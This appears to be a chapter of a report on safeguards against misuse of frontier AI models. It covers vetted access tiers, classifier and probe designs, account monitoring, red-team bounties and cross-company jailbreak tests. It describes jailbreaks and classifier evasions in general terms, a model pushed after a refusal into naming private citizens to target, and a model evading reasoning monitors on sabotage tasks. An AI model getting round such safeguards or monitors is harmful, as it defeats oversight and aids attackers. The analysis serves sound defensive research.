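
### Why vetting allows weaker filters

OpenAI describes trusted access as giving vetted defenders fewer refusals while still restricting requests that could cause real harm. The earlier worked example shows when reducing refusals is safe. It assumed 50 serious attempts a year and a model that added u = 0.01 to each attempt's chance of success, so filters had to stop 98% of attempts to keep the risk within 0.01 catastrophes a year.

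Suppose the developer now divides its users into the public (p) and a vetted group (v). The yearly risk becomes

u × [Aₚ × (1 − bₚ) + Aᵥ × (1 − bᵥ)],

where each A is the number of attempts from that group and each b is the share that safeguards stop. If only one of the 50 attempts comes from the vetted group, and the public filters stop 99% of the other 49, the public contributes 0.0049 a year. That leaves 0.0051 of the tolerance, so safeguards for the vetted group need to stop only 51% less than all attempts, or 49%. The public filters, however, had to become stricter, going from 98% to 99%, to make room for the vetted group's weaker ones.

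The calculation depends heavily on how well the vetting works. If safeguards stopped only 5% of vetted users' attempts, roughly the share of requests that GPT-5.6-Cyber did not complete, the vetted group could make no more than about one serious attempt every two years. OpenAI also monitors these accounts and knows whom to hold responsible, so refusals are not the only obstacle to a vetted attacker. But u is probably higher in this group, because its members tend to be skilled and use a model trained for the work.

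### Stolen and resold accounts

The developer vets a customer, but anyone with the customer's login can use the model. Some of the attackers in the NCSC's November report used commercial models through illegal resellers. A vetted account should be worth more to a criminal than an ordinary one because it gets answers that ordinary accounts don't, though these cases don't show that anyone has resold a vetted account.

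OpenAI bans sharing and reselling access, and backs the ban with technical controls. Since September, individual Daybreak users have had to use hardware security keys, small devices that prevent anyone from logging in with a stolen password alone. For GPT-6 Cyber, the approved list of network addresses normally stops a thief who copies a company's API key from using it elsewhere.

These controls work better against theft than against a dishonest customer. A company could sell its access by forwarding outsiders' requests from its own approved address. An intruder inside the company's network could also send requests from there. To catch either, OpenAI would have to notice that the requests did not fit the customer's stated work. Its guides to Daybreak give no figures for stolen, resold or revoked accounts, so outsiders can't judge how often the controls fail.

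### Vetted users who turn malicious

A real job in security doesn't guarantee honesty. In December 2025, two Americans pleaded guilty in a US federal court to extorting companies with the BlackCat ransomware. One had managed responses to cyberattacks, and the other had negotiated with ransomware gangs on behalf of victims. The case wasn't about access to AI models, but trusted access schemes are meant to admit people with this kind of background. Checks on their employers and their professional need for hacking tools might well have found nothing wrong.

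Checks on a business also leave much of the vetting of individuals to the customer, whose administrator decides which employees get access. A large security firm may have hundreds of suitable employees and one who is a risk because they are in debt or angry with the company. Limiting access to named staff reduces the number of people who could misuse the model and makes misuse easier to trace. The rule about testing only authorised systems is harder to enforce, because a request to break into a server can look the same whether or not the server's owner has authorised the test.

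Vetting users doesn't stop a model from causing harm by doing something it wasn't asked to do. OpenAI acknowledges that running models with reduced safeguards adds risk from misalignment as well as misuse. It therefore encourages Daybreak customers to run security work in isolated environments and to use a mode of Codex that reviews actions needing special permissions before they happen.

### Defenders who are shut out

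Restrictions also keep out people who would use a model for legitimate purposes. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that, by August 2026, many cyber defenders had been running into high refusal rates across the leading models. Approval did not always solve the problem. OpenAI had built GPT-5.5-Cyber for trusted users, but it completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests in the company's test, and security researchers complained of persistent refusals.

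One early user's account suggests what an excluded team might miss. The chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps said that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish tasks where earlier models had been stuck, on and off, for weeks. OpenAI chose to publish this testimonial, so it probably describes one of the better results.

For more ordinary defence, the loss was smaller, at least in August. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the general GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of finding flaws in a codebase and reporting them well, which OpenAI attributes to the cyber model sometimes writing shorter, less detailed reports. A defender who only needed to find and fix bugs, not attack anything, could therefore do very well with Blue. That may no longer be true, because OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks, and Blue alone gives no general right to reduced refusals on Astra.

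### The fairness objection

O’Shei (2026) argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that vetted access protects companies that can afford expensive compliance contracts, while the open-source projects they depend on have no such budgets. Their maintainers then have to deal with the flaws that other people's tools find. O’Shei names Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the organisations using GPT-6 Cyber. Mozilla's inclusion shows that the scheme reaches some open-source developers, but Mozilla is well known and has its own security team. A volunteer who maintains a small library used by thousands of companies can't apply for Red as an individual.

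Governments are better placed than volunteers, since they have their own application route for Blue. The developers deciding whom to trust also have a commercial interest in admitting customers, though this doesn't mean they will approve unsafe ones for money. Shao reports that OpenAI sees cybersecurity as an important way to increase its sales to businesses, and that the research firm Gartner expects the AI security market to nearly double to $51.3 billion this year. Google and Anthropic are competing for the same customers. Google's Fairwind Program, for example, offers vetted defenders the Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails.

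OpenAI replies that it wants to get these abilities to as many trusted defenders as possible before attackers have them. Its *Daybreak* page advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders. Through its partner programme, described in OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), security companies build the models into products and services that other organisations already use. A hospital could therefore benefit without passing OpenAI's checks itself. OpenAI also reports the flaws it finds to the software's maintainers, so users of Linux or Firefox can get the fixes without taking part in Daybreak.

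This addresses the complaint about cost better than the complaint about eligibility. Credits don't help a volunteer who isn't allowed to apply for the most useful tier, and a small project can receive more reports of flaws than it can handle, even when every report is correct. Letting open-source foundations apply on behalf of maintainers, and take responsibility for them, might give some of these volunteers access without opening Red to unknown individuals.

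Giving everyone the same access at the same time would probably leave small projects worse off, because their maintainers would get the tools on the same day as attackers, who need to find only one unfixed flaw. It is better for small projects if some organisations get access first, provided those organisations use the head start to fix shared software as well as their own. The head start may be short. Anthropic went from giving a few dozen organisations access to releasing a public model of the same class in less than three months. That model had strong safeguards, but a competitor could end the advantage by releasing comparable weights.

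## Blocking dangerous requests and monitoring use

Most users of a public model have not been vetted, so the developer has to limit misuse in other ways. It can block dangerous requests and answers in the seconds the model takes to respond. It can also monitor use by searching the records of many requests, often from several accounts, for signs of misuse. Monitoring may take weeks to lead to any action.

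### One request from login to ban

When a customer asks a model how to make a known virus spread more easily between people, the developer's system checks the account before the model receives the request. It reads the login, the location of the connection, any earlier flags and any exemption from the filters, then decides almost instantly whether to accept the request and which rules to apply. Wrongly rejecting a customer cuts off their access altogether. An attacker who passes this check still has to get past the later safeguards. Stolen logins are a weak point. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an extortion group that used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack further organisations. Its requests would have appeared to come from a legitimate customer.

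The model itself may then refuse. Developers teach it to refuse after the main training, by showing it dangerous requests with suitable refusals and rewarding it for similar behaviour. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* groups this with filtering dangerous material out of the training data, since both change the model rather than the service around it. The model reads the whole conversation and decides as it starts to write, so a refusal adds no delay. But the attacker is talking to the model that decides, and can keep trying to change its decision. In one case Anthropic describes, Claude refused to write a report on suppressing unrest for a user linked to a Chinese police academy, but after further prompting it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens to target.

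The account check can also affect what the model refuses. OpenAI enforces its stricter limits for risky accounts partly by training Astra to refuse more of their dual-use requests, meaning requests that could serve a good or a harmful purpose.

An input classifier also reads the request and gives it a score. If the score is above a set level, the system blocks the request. An attacker can fool the classifier but can't make it write the dangerous answer, because it outputs only a score. When the classifier wrongly flags a harmless question, the user gets a refusal or, with Claude Fable, an answer from a weaker model.

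An output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. This catches requests that seemed harmless but led to a dangerous answer. The classifier has to act before the dangerous part appears, because the attacker keeps whatever has already reached the screen. A false alarm cuts off a legitimate answer mid-sentence.

The system then logs the exchange, along with any flags. Nobody can investigate later without this log, but if it leaks, it exposes the customer's private work. In its 2025 plan for the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic said it would run more powerful classifiers offline to find successful and attempted jailbreaks. An offline classifier can be slower and use more compute because no user is waiting for it. Staff then read some of the exchanges it flags.

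Finally, the developer can ban the user or take a milder step against the account, such as switching off one tool. Anthropic made this possible for accounts that misuse Claude's ability to operate a computer. A mistaken ban may cut a business off from a service it depends on, so a ban needs stronger evidence than a block does. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 10 million requests are dangerous. A classifier that catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest also flags about 5,000 harmless requests, so fewer than one in fifty of its flags is correct. It may be reasonable to block every flagged request, but not to ban everyone who sent one.

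Several safeguards in a row can meet a requirement that none could meet alone. If refusals stopped 90% of attempts and classifiers stopped 90% of the remainder, only 1% would get through, which would satisfy the 98% requirement in the earlier worked example. But skilled attackers look for wording that defeats both. A classifier that stops 90% of all attacks may therefore stop far fewer of those that got past the refusals, so a developer has to test the safeguards together.

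### How written rules become a classifier

Anthropic's best-documented filters are its Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Staff first write a set of rules, called a "constitution", which might forbid instructions for making a nerve agent but permit an explanation of how nerve agents affect the body.

The researchers use these rules to generate many artificial examples, each labelled as harmful or harmless. They train the classifiers on these examples, along with altered versions to make the classifiers harder to fool and large pools of ordinary harmless text to reduce false alarms. When a new danger appears, staff can rewrite the rules and generate new examples without waiting to collect real attacks.

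The first version had one classifier for requests and another for answers. NeuronFeed reports that 183 people spent over 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, and that none found a universal jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, according to Anthropic's summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). An updated version stopped about 95% of jailbreak attempts. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

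The output classifier in this design read answers without the questions that had produced them, so it could miss answers that looked harmless on their own but dangerous next to the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that exploited this weakness but also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. The gap between the two results worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find methods that reduced the model's capability less.

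### The 2026 version

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It reads the request, then checks the answer in batches as the model writes it, with the request as context. The new classifier roughly halved the rate at which red-teamers found serious jailbreaks, but cost 50% more to run.

To reduce the cost, the researchers put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one. It read all the traffic and passed on about a tenth. Because its flags led only to a check by the larger classifier, the researchers could set it to flag much more than they would want to block.

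In the final system, an even cheaper detector, called a linear probe, does the initial screening. As a model writes each token (a word or part of one), it produces a long list of internal numbers, its activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z = W · ψ + b.

Here ψ is the list of activations, W the list of weights and b a constant. A high z means the exchange looks harmful. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

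A single odd word can produce a high score, so during training the researchers averaged z over 16 tokens. They also had to deal with labels that apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange may begin with several harmless paragraphs, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring those paragraphs as harmless. The researchers therefore gave each position t a weight in training of

w(t) = exp(z̄(t)) / Σ exp(z̄(s)),

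where z̄ is the averaged score and the sum runs over every position s in the exchange. Positions with low scores count for almost nothing, so the probe can call the opening harmless without penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange has a large weight, which teaches the probe not to raise it.

If the probe's score passes a set level, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores, giving the probe 55% of the weight. The combination beat either detector alone. It also beat a pair of separate classifiers, apparently because the probe's mistakes and the classifier's were more independent of each other.

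The table compares the four designs. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Red-team attempts | Serious jailbreaks found | Requests refused in normal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
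| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small, then large exchange classifier | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The added cost has clearly fallen a lot, and Anthropic says the final system adds only about 1% to the cost of running the model. The gain in security over the older design is less certain. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, but would still have turned up one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The four designs also protected different Claude models, and some of the questions changed.

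Anthropic compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the first version's 0.38%. But the researchers' own copy of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the improvement seems to come from something other than the new architecture. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two-stage design that preceded it.

Red-teamers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in roughly 1,700 hours of testing. Experts working outside the bounty programme had found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design, with a lot of effort and automated tools. The January 2026 figures are for the system guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has updated its classifiers since then, and reports bounties on three generations of its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026.

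### Looking across requests and accounts

A monitor that checks each exchange separately, however accurate, would miss a harmful task that someone had split into harmless parts. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives the example of a person who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question could come from a network administrator, but together they may point to a planned break-in.

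Anthropic found such a pattern in the account of a user who was buying goods for Russian government and defence customers in breach of European trade controls. The user asked Claude for price quotes, tender documents and supplier lists, which all looked routine. The purpose became clear from briefings to the user's director, which described the route through a third country as a way around the controls.

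No company can have people read all its traffic, so reviewers must choose what to read. Random sampling is simple and can find kinds of misuse that nobody has written a rule for. If reviewers read a random 1% of conversations, they have a 1% chance of seeing any particular one, but a 63% chance of seeing at least one of a hundred bad conversations from the same account. Sampling therefore works much better against sustained campaigns than against a single dangerous answer.

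Automated summaries let reviewers look for misuse across many conversations. A model condenses each conversation into a few lines, then another pass compares the summaries from one account, or from accounts that share a payment card or network. A reviewer can see from a page of summaries that an account has been used for one suspicious project for a month. The summaries may omit important details, so reviewers still need access to the original conversations.

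Developers can also use what monitoring finds to improve the filters. After researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks it in over 99% of cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. That figure covers only the reported method, and attackers may use a different one next.

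Monitoring also covers harm that the user never asked for. OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning whenever customers use the model with tools, at what the company calls "significant compute cost". Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what its reasoning shows, and it sometimes evaded the monitors on certain sabotage tasks when OpenAI told it to. OpenAI has mostly seen such evasion when it instructed the model to hide, and Astra broke fewer safety restrictions overall than its predecessor. But these results mean the monitor offers weaker protection against a model trying to avoid detection.

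### A grant application that passed the filters

One of Anthropic's five published biology cases shows what monitoring can add. Someone used Claude Opus 5 for about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. Claude supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. The project would identify genes that help these viruses evade the immune system and test whether deleting one made the virus weaker in mice. The classifiers allowed the conversation because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen it.

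Anthropic later examined the account and banned it. The user had created it with a randomly generated email address shortly before using it, and had connected through anonymising servers in the United States. The logins led to proxies shared with a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned. The user was a reseller passing on requests from more than a dozen unrelated people, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days.

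The case is good evidence that account records can reveal problems that no single exchange shows. It is weaker evidence of a planned attack, since Anthropic doesn't allege that any of the scientists in its five cases intended harm. The clear violation was the hidden resale of access. The ban came only after Claude had finished the application.

In two other cases, the classifier largely did not interfere with researchers working on venoms and toxins. Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from making known weapons, whereas these researchers were experts working on new compounds that might become either medicines or poisons. Anthropic concluded that a classifier alone cannot both permit the good uses and prevent the bad ones, because it can't reliably detect the user's intent. For the most advanced biology, Anthropic now considers trusted access the only safe option. The company has an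 interest in defending its restrictions, but these two cases support its argument.

### What happens after a ban

Banned users often return. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for a project to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Staff investigated despite the block because the project was to take place at a military research institute. They uncovered a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in unsupported countries hidden access to Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, had partners take down the relay networks and informed other AI companies and governments, but the operator was back within days.

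The platform's developers also set it up to use a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. A filter can therefore move misuse to another company's model without reducing it, and the first company then has no record of what happens next. This gives companies a strong practical reason to share what they find, because otherwise each has to discover the same operator for itself.

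Sharing findings also helps when an operation uses several companies' models. A studio based in China ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as real people, using over 4,700 personas in two weeks. A second company's model suggested replies for paid workers, and a third system produced the pictures. Any single exchange looked like ordinary role-play. Anthropic shared its findings with the other AI companies and told Apple and Google how the apps evaded review.

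Anthropic also publishes threat reports, which describe selected cases so that others can recognise the methods. Its September 2026 report covers seven areas, from hacking to biology, over about eight months. Anthropic found no malicious use of Fable or Mythos for cyberattacks, and notes that these models have strong safeguards. That is encouraging, but such reports include only the misuse Anthropic detected, so outsiders can't use them to calculate what share of misuse Anthropic's monitoring catches.

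Banning a user doesn't undo work that is already complete. One user had Claude help build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The system covered about 25 million SIM cards. It runs on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic closed the user's account.

### When one switch turns off both safeguards

Blocking and monitoring can back each other up only if they don't fail together. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a serious failure of both. Anthropic pays outside contractors to converse with its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use switched off the biology classifiers for these conversations. It also stopped the system from recording flags or sending them for review. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the vendors who hired them lacked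 screening that could stop even a low-skilled attacker.

The raw transcripts survived, so Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, but 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and nearly all the rest from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This suggests the gap did little harm, though that conclusion depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognised dangerous material. Anthropic also concluded that similar undiscovered gaps had become more likely. Figures for how many attacks a classifier stops exclude traffic that never passes through it, so a developer also needs to check what share of its traffic the classifiers cover.

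### How a more dangerous model changes the settings

When a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer usually tightens existing safeguards by widening the range of blocked topics, lowering the score at which a classifier blocks, keeping logs for longer or narrowing the exemptions. Developers rarely install a completely new kind of filter. The table shows how Anthropic's settings differ between its most capable public model and its less capable models.

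| Setting | Claude Opus and Sonnet | Claude Fable 5 and its successors |
|---|---|---|
| Biology that the classifiers aim to block | Help that would let novices make known weapons | Also professional dual-use work, such as virology, toxicology and molecular design |
| How readily they block | Fairly narrow filters | Almost all biology at launch in June 2026; a smaller safety margin since August |
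| Logs for businesses with a no-retention agreement | None | 30 days by default, with exceptions for eligible customers |
| Vetted users | Looser safeguards on the same models | Looser safeguards through Mythos, which shares the underlying model |

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable into prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the company may allow, monitor or block a request depending on its category. Monitoring without blocking is useful for work such as scanning code for flaws, which defenders do every day and attackers do before a break-in. On Opus and Sonnet, Anthropic blocks both prohibited requests, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual-use requests, such as exploiting a flaw. Vetted professionals can have the block on high-risk requests relaxed, but not the block on prohibited ones. In October 2026, Anthropic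 replaced its single level of exemption with three.

Fable's stricter biology settings did not depend on a formal threshold. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had changed its novel-weapons threshold from models that could "significantly help" attackers to models that could replace scarce experts. In August, the company said its models might meet the old description but did not meet the new one. By then it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. Anthropic was cautious in acting on its estimate of the danger, but no one could have predicted the settings solely from the thresholds the model had crossed.

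### Blocked science and security work

pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports an immediate backlash from AI researchers when Fable 5 began sending questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to an older model. Anthropic had expected frustration. It chose broad filters because the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months, as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains. People who wanted to write software got the model early, and biologists bore most of the cost.

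In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. The change mainly helped students, people asking about laboratory results or symptoms, and doctors with clinical questions. It helped professional biologists much less, because Fable still redirects dual-use work. Anthropic says the model "isn't yet usable" for biology research and drug development.

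Some of that work is hard to separate from the dangerous kind. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A better classifier can recognise more harmless requests, but it can't distinguish an honest researcher from an attacker when both would ask for the same thing.

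If virologists send 0.1% of all requests, a filter with an average refusal rate of only 0.05% could still be blocking half of theirs. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, even at the same overall refusal rate on ordinary conversations. Developers could show such differences by publishing refusal rates for each profession or field.

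### Privacy and customers who keep no logs

Monitoring requires storing conversations, which may contain medical records, unpublished research or a company's source code. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets out the limits on its logs for Fable and Mythos. By default, no employee can read them. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation in certain cases, such as when an automated system has flagged it, and every access goes into a record they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the logs after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. These rules limit casual access by employees, but customers still have to trust Anthropic to follow them.

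Banks, hospitals and law firms may have legal duties that restrict who can see certain documents, even if they trust the AI developer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a planned system, designed with more than 100 companies, that would let such customers store the logs and hold the encryption keys themselves. Automated monitoring would search a moving window of recent traffic for serious misuse and stolen logins and send any warnings to the customer's staff, so no one at Anthropic would need to read the conversations. OpenAI has previewed its own system, which it says can detect risks over time without access to sensitive customer data.

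The chikungunya case shows why developers are reluctant to go without logs. The platform sent its users' requests through a service that retained no data, in order to hide what the requests contained. After the bans, those users could still reach Claude through that service.

Keeping logs with the customer solves part of this problem. A bank whose login has been stolen wants to know and can act on a warning at once. But if the customer is misusing the model or reselling access, the warning goes to the people responsible. Anthropic could reduce this risk by letting the automated system suspend an account after repeated serious flags, without showing anyone at Anthropic the conversations.

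## Testing whether deployment safeguards are strong enough

In the earlier worked example, a model that added 0.01 to each attempt's chance of success needed safeguards that stop at least 98% of attempts. To test whether real safeguards meet such a requirement, a developer has to attack them and choose what to measure. The simplest measure is the share of attacks blocked. Testers can also record how many hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, how much useful help an attacker gets, and how long the developer takes to notice and fix a failure.

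### The share of attacks blocked

A computer can send thousands of known attacks to a model overnight, so the share blocked is cheap to measure and convenient for comparing two versions of a filter. But it counts single tries, whereas the 98% requirement applies to whole attempts, and an attacker may try many times during one attempt. If a filter blocks each try with probability q, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries gets through is

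1 − qⁿ.

For q = 0.98 and n = 50, this is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

| Share of single tries blocked | At least one success in 10 tries | In 50 tries | In 200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| 98% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

The share of attempts a filter blocks can make it look stronger than it is against people who keep trying. If attempts were independent and an attacker needed only one success, a filter would have to block 99.96% of attempts to stop 98% of the people who each try fifty times. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* estimates that skilled attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. If those attempts were independent, this would correspond to blocking about 93% of them.

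Real tries are not independent, so the formula can be too pessimistic or too optimistic. A filter that blocks 98% of tries could stop nearly all attackers or very few. Suppose 2% of attackers know a wording that always works and the rest never find one. If everyone tries equally often, the filter blocks 98% of tries, and only 2% of attackers ever get through, however long they keep going. But attackers learn from refusals, so someone's fiftieth try may be much more likely to succeed than their first.

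The share of attacks that a safeguard blocks depends partly on which attacks the tester includes. Adding a thousand old attacks that every filter stops would raise the share without making anyone safer.

### Why one reusable jailbreak matters so much

An attacker working on a weapon usually needs many answers, so the time spent on each one matters. The invented attacker from earlier needs 60. If each answer requires its own jailbreak that takes two hours to find, getting past the safeguards takes 120 hours. A universal jailbreak that takes 40 hours to find gives access to all 60 answers, and anyone who gets a copy can skip the search. Ten such attackers would need a total of 1,200 hours with separate jailbreaks, but 40 if they shared the universal one. In a test of thousands of attacks, this universal jailbreak would count as a single failure.

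In February 2025, Anthropic ran a public jailbreaking challenge with eight levels. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions with the system. Four teams passed every level and earned $55,000 between them. One used a universal jailbreak, one used a nearly universal jailbreak, and two combined several individual ones. Even one universal jailbreak could have helped many other people if it had been shared.

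Developers also measure how long experts need to find a universal jailbreak. By this measure, the best safeguards have improved a lot. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, needed minutes in earlier tests and several hours in later ones. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement. AISI still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* adds that robustness varied widely, which AISI attributed mostly to how much effort and money each company had put into its defences.

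When testers find no jailbreak, the hours they spent give only a rough lower limit on the average time needed to find one. Red-teamers found no universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours of attacks on the classifiers Anthropic described in January 2026. If discoveries came at a constant rate, that rate could still be as high as one every 570 hours or so, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ten thousand people who each spent an hour attacking the system after release could then find about 17. Anthropic warned in its 2025 account of the ASL-3 safeguards that their effectiveness might change over time.

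Safeguards can also be measured by how much money it takes to break them. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. If nobody claims such a reward, finding a jailbreak probably costs more than that, unless the finder can sell it elsewhere for more. Clymer and colleagues consider attackers with less than $30,000 to spend. Their hypothetical developer monitors black markets and buys any jailbreak such an attacker could afford.

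### How much help gets through, and for how long

Two jailbreaks may get a model to answer the same questions, but one may produce complete instructions while the other produces a vague summary with a missing step. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose grading each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). The grades also account for jailbreaks that make the model less capable. An average grade can still mislead, because ten half-complete answers may be useless to a beginner but enough for an expert who can fill the gaps.

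Testing how well people can plan an attack with a model's help comes closer to measuring the real danger than grading the model's individual answers. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a trial in which 527 people without specialist knowledge used a model to help them write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and 67 experts judged the plans. A developer could run such a trial with safeguards on and off to measure how much help the safeguards remove. But repeating it for every update to a filter would be expensive, and since nobody carried out the plans, the trial could not show whether they would have worked.

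The remaining measure is how long a failure lasts. If safeguards stop 99% of attempts when they work and none when they are broken, and they are broken for a fraction d of the year, they stop on average

0.99 × (1 − d)

of attempts. To stay at 98%, d can be at most about 1%, or 3.7 days a year. With two failures in a year, the developer would have less than two days each time to notice the problem and fix it.

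This calculation assumes that attempts are spread evenly over the year and finish quickly. News of a jailbreak may attract attackers, which would make even a short failure worse. But if an attacker's project takes months, a jailbreak that works for three days may contribute little to it. Clymer and colleagues give their hypothetical developer one month to bring the risk back under control, less than the three months the risk took to cross the threshold in their simulated failure.

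### Anthropic's automated red team and its bug bounties

A bug bounty pays outsiders for each flaw they report. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. It wanted to prepare for more sophisticated attackers than a bounty can simulate, including states with large teams. The target date was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists the goal as completed on 6 October 2026.

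Anthropic compared its automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September 2026. The comparison used the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers, for 24 question-classifier pairs. The system matched the best human submission in one pair and beat it in the other 23. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

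This is strong evidence that the automated system is better at this particular task, even though the 24 pairs are not independent of one another. It is harder to tell how much better, because Anthropic set the test and judged the result itself, and has not yet published how it scored the attacks, how many tries the system made or what they cost. It is also unclear from the short account whether the system had advantages that an outsider lacks, such as freedom from account bans. Anthropic plans to publish a fuller account.

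The result means that developers can now test a new classifier more rigorously in two days than they previously could in months. It also weakens older evidence. If a classifier survived a long bounty, the participants could not beat it, but a well-funded attacker with similar software might have. Anthropic is not the only organization that can build such software. AISI announced in February 2026 that it had its own automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. As attackers automate, hours of human effort will become a poorer measure of how difficult an attack is. The number of requests an attack needs may then matter more, because a developer may notice thousands of strange requests and ban the accounts behind them.

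### An outside test of four companies' models

In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tested leading models from xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI with combinations of widely available jailbreak methods. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and experts put together 500 (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The harmful requests were about five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. The researchers called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one field.

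| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The cost differed by more than a hundredfold between the weakest and strongest models, using a statistical lower limit for the two models with no failures. Someone stopped by one company's safeguards can therefore switch to another company's model at little expense. Results also varied by field. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four fields.

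Under xAI's limit, a model must answer fewer than one in twenty restricted queries. A model might meet that limit if the test used only plain requests, but each of 385 expert jailbreaks succeeded against Grok 4.5 more than three-quarters of the time in at least one field.

Finding no universal jailbreak for Claude or GPT in 1,000 random draws is encouraging, but it is compatible with up to about 0.3% of the combinations being universal jailbreaks. With more than 100 million possible combinations, that could mean some 300,000 jailbreaks. The researchers also left out adaptive attacks, which adjust to the model's responses and are often more powerful. They present their standard as a minimum that a model can meet and still be insecure, though a model that fails it lacks protections that competitors already use.

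Attackers who can adapt get further. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's red team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model after about six hours. A beginner might need weeks to do what took some of the world's best red-teamers six hours, or minutes if the beginner can copy the result. AISI shares its findings with the companies so they can fix the weaknesses.

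### From test results to a safety case

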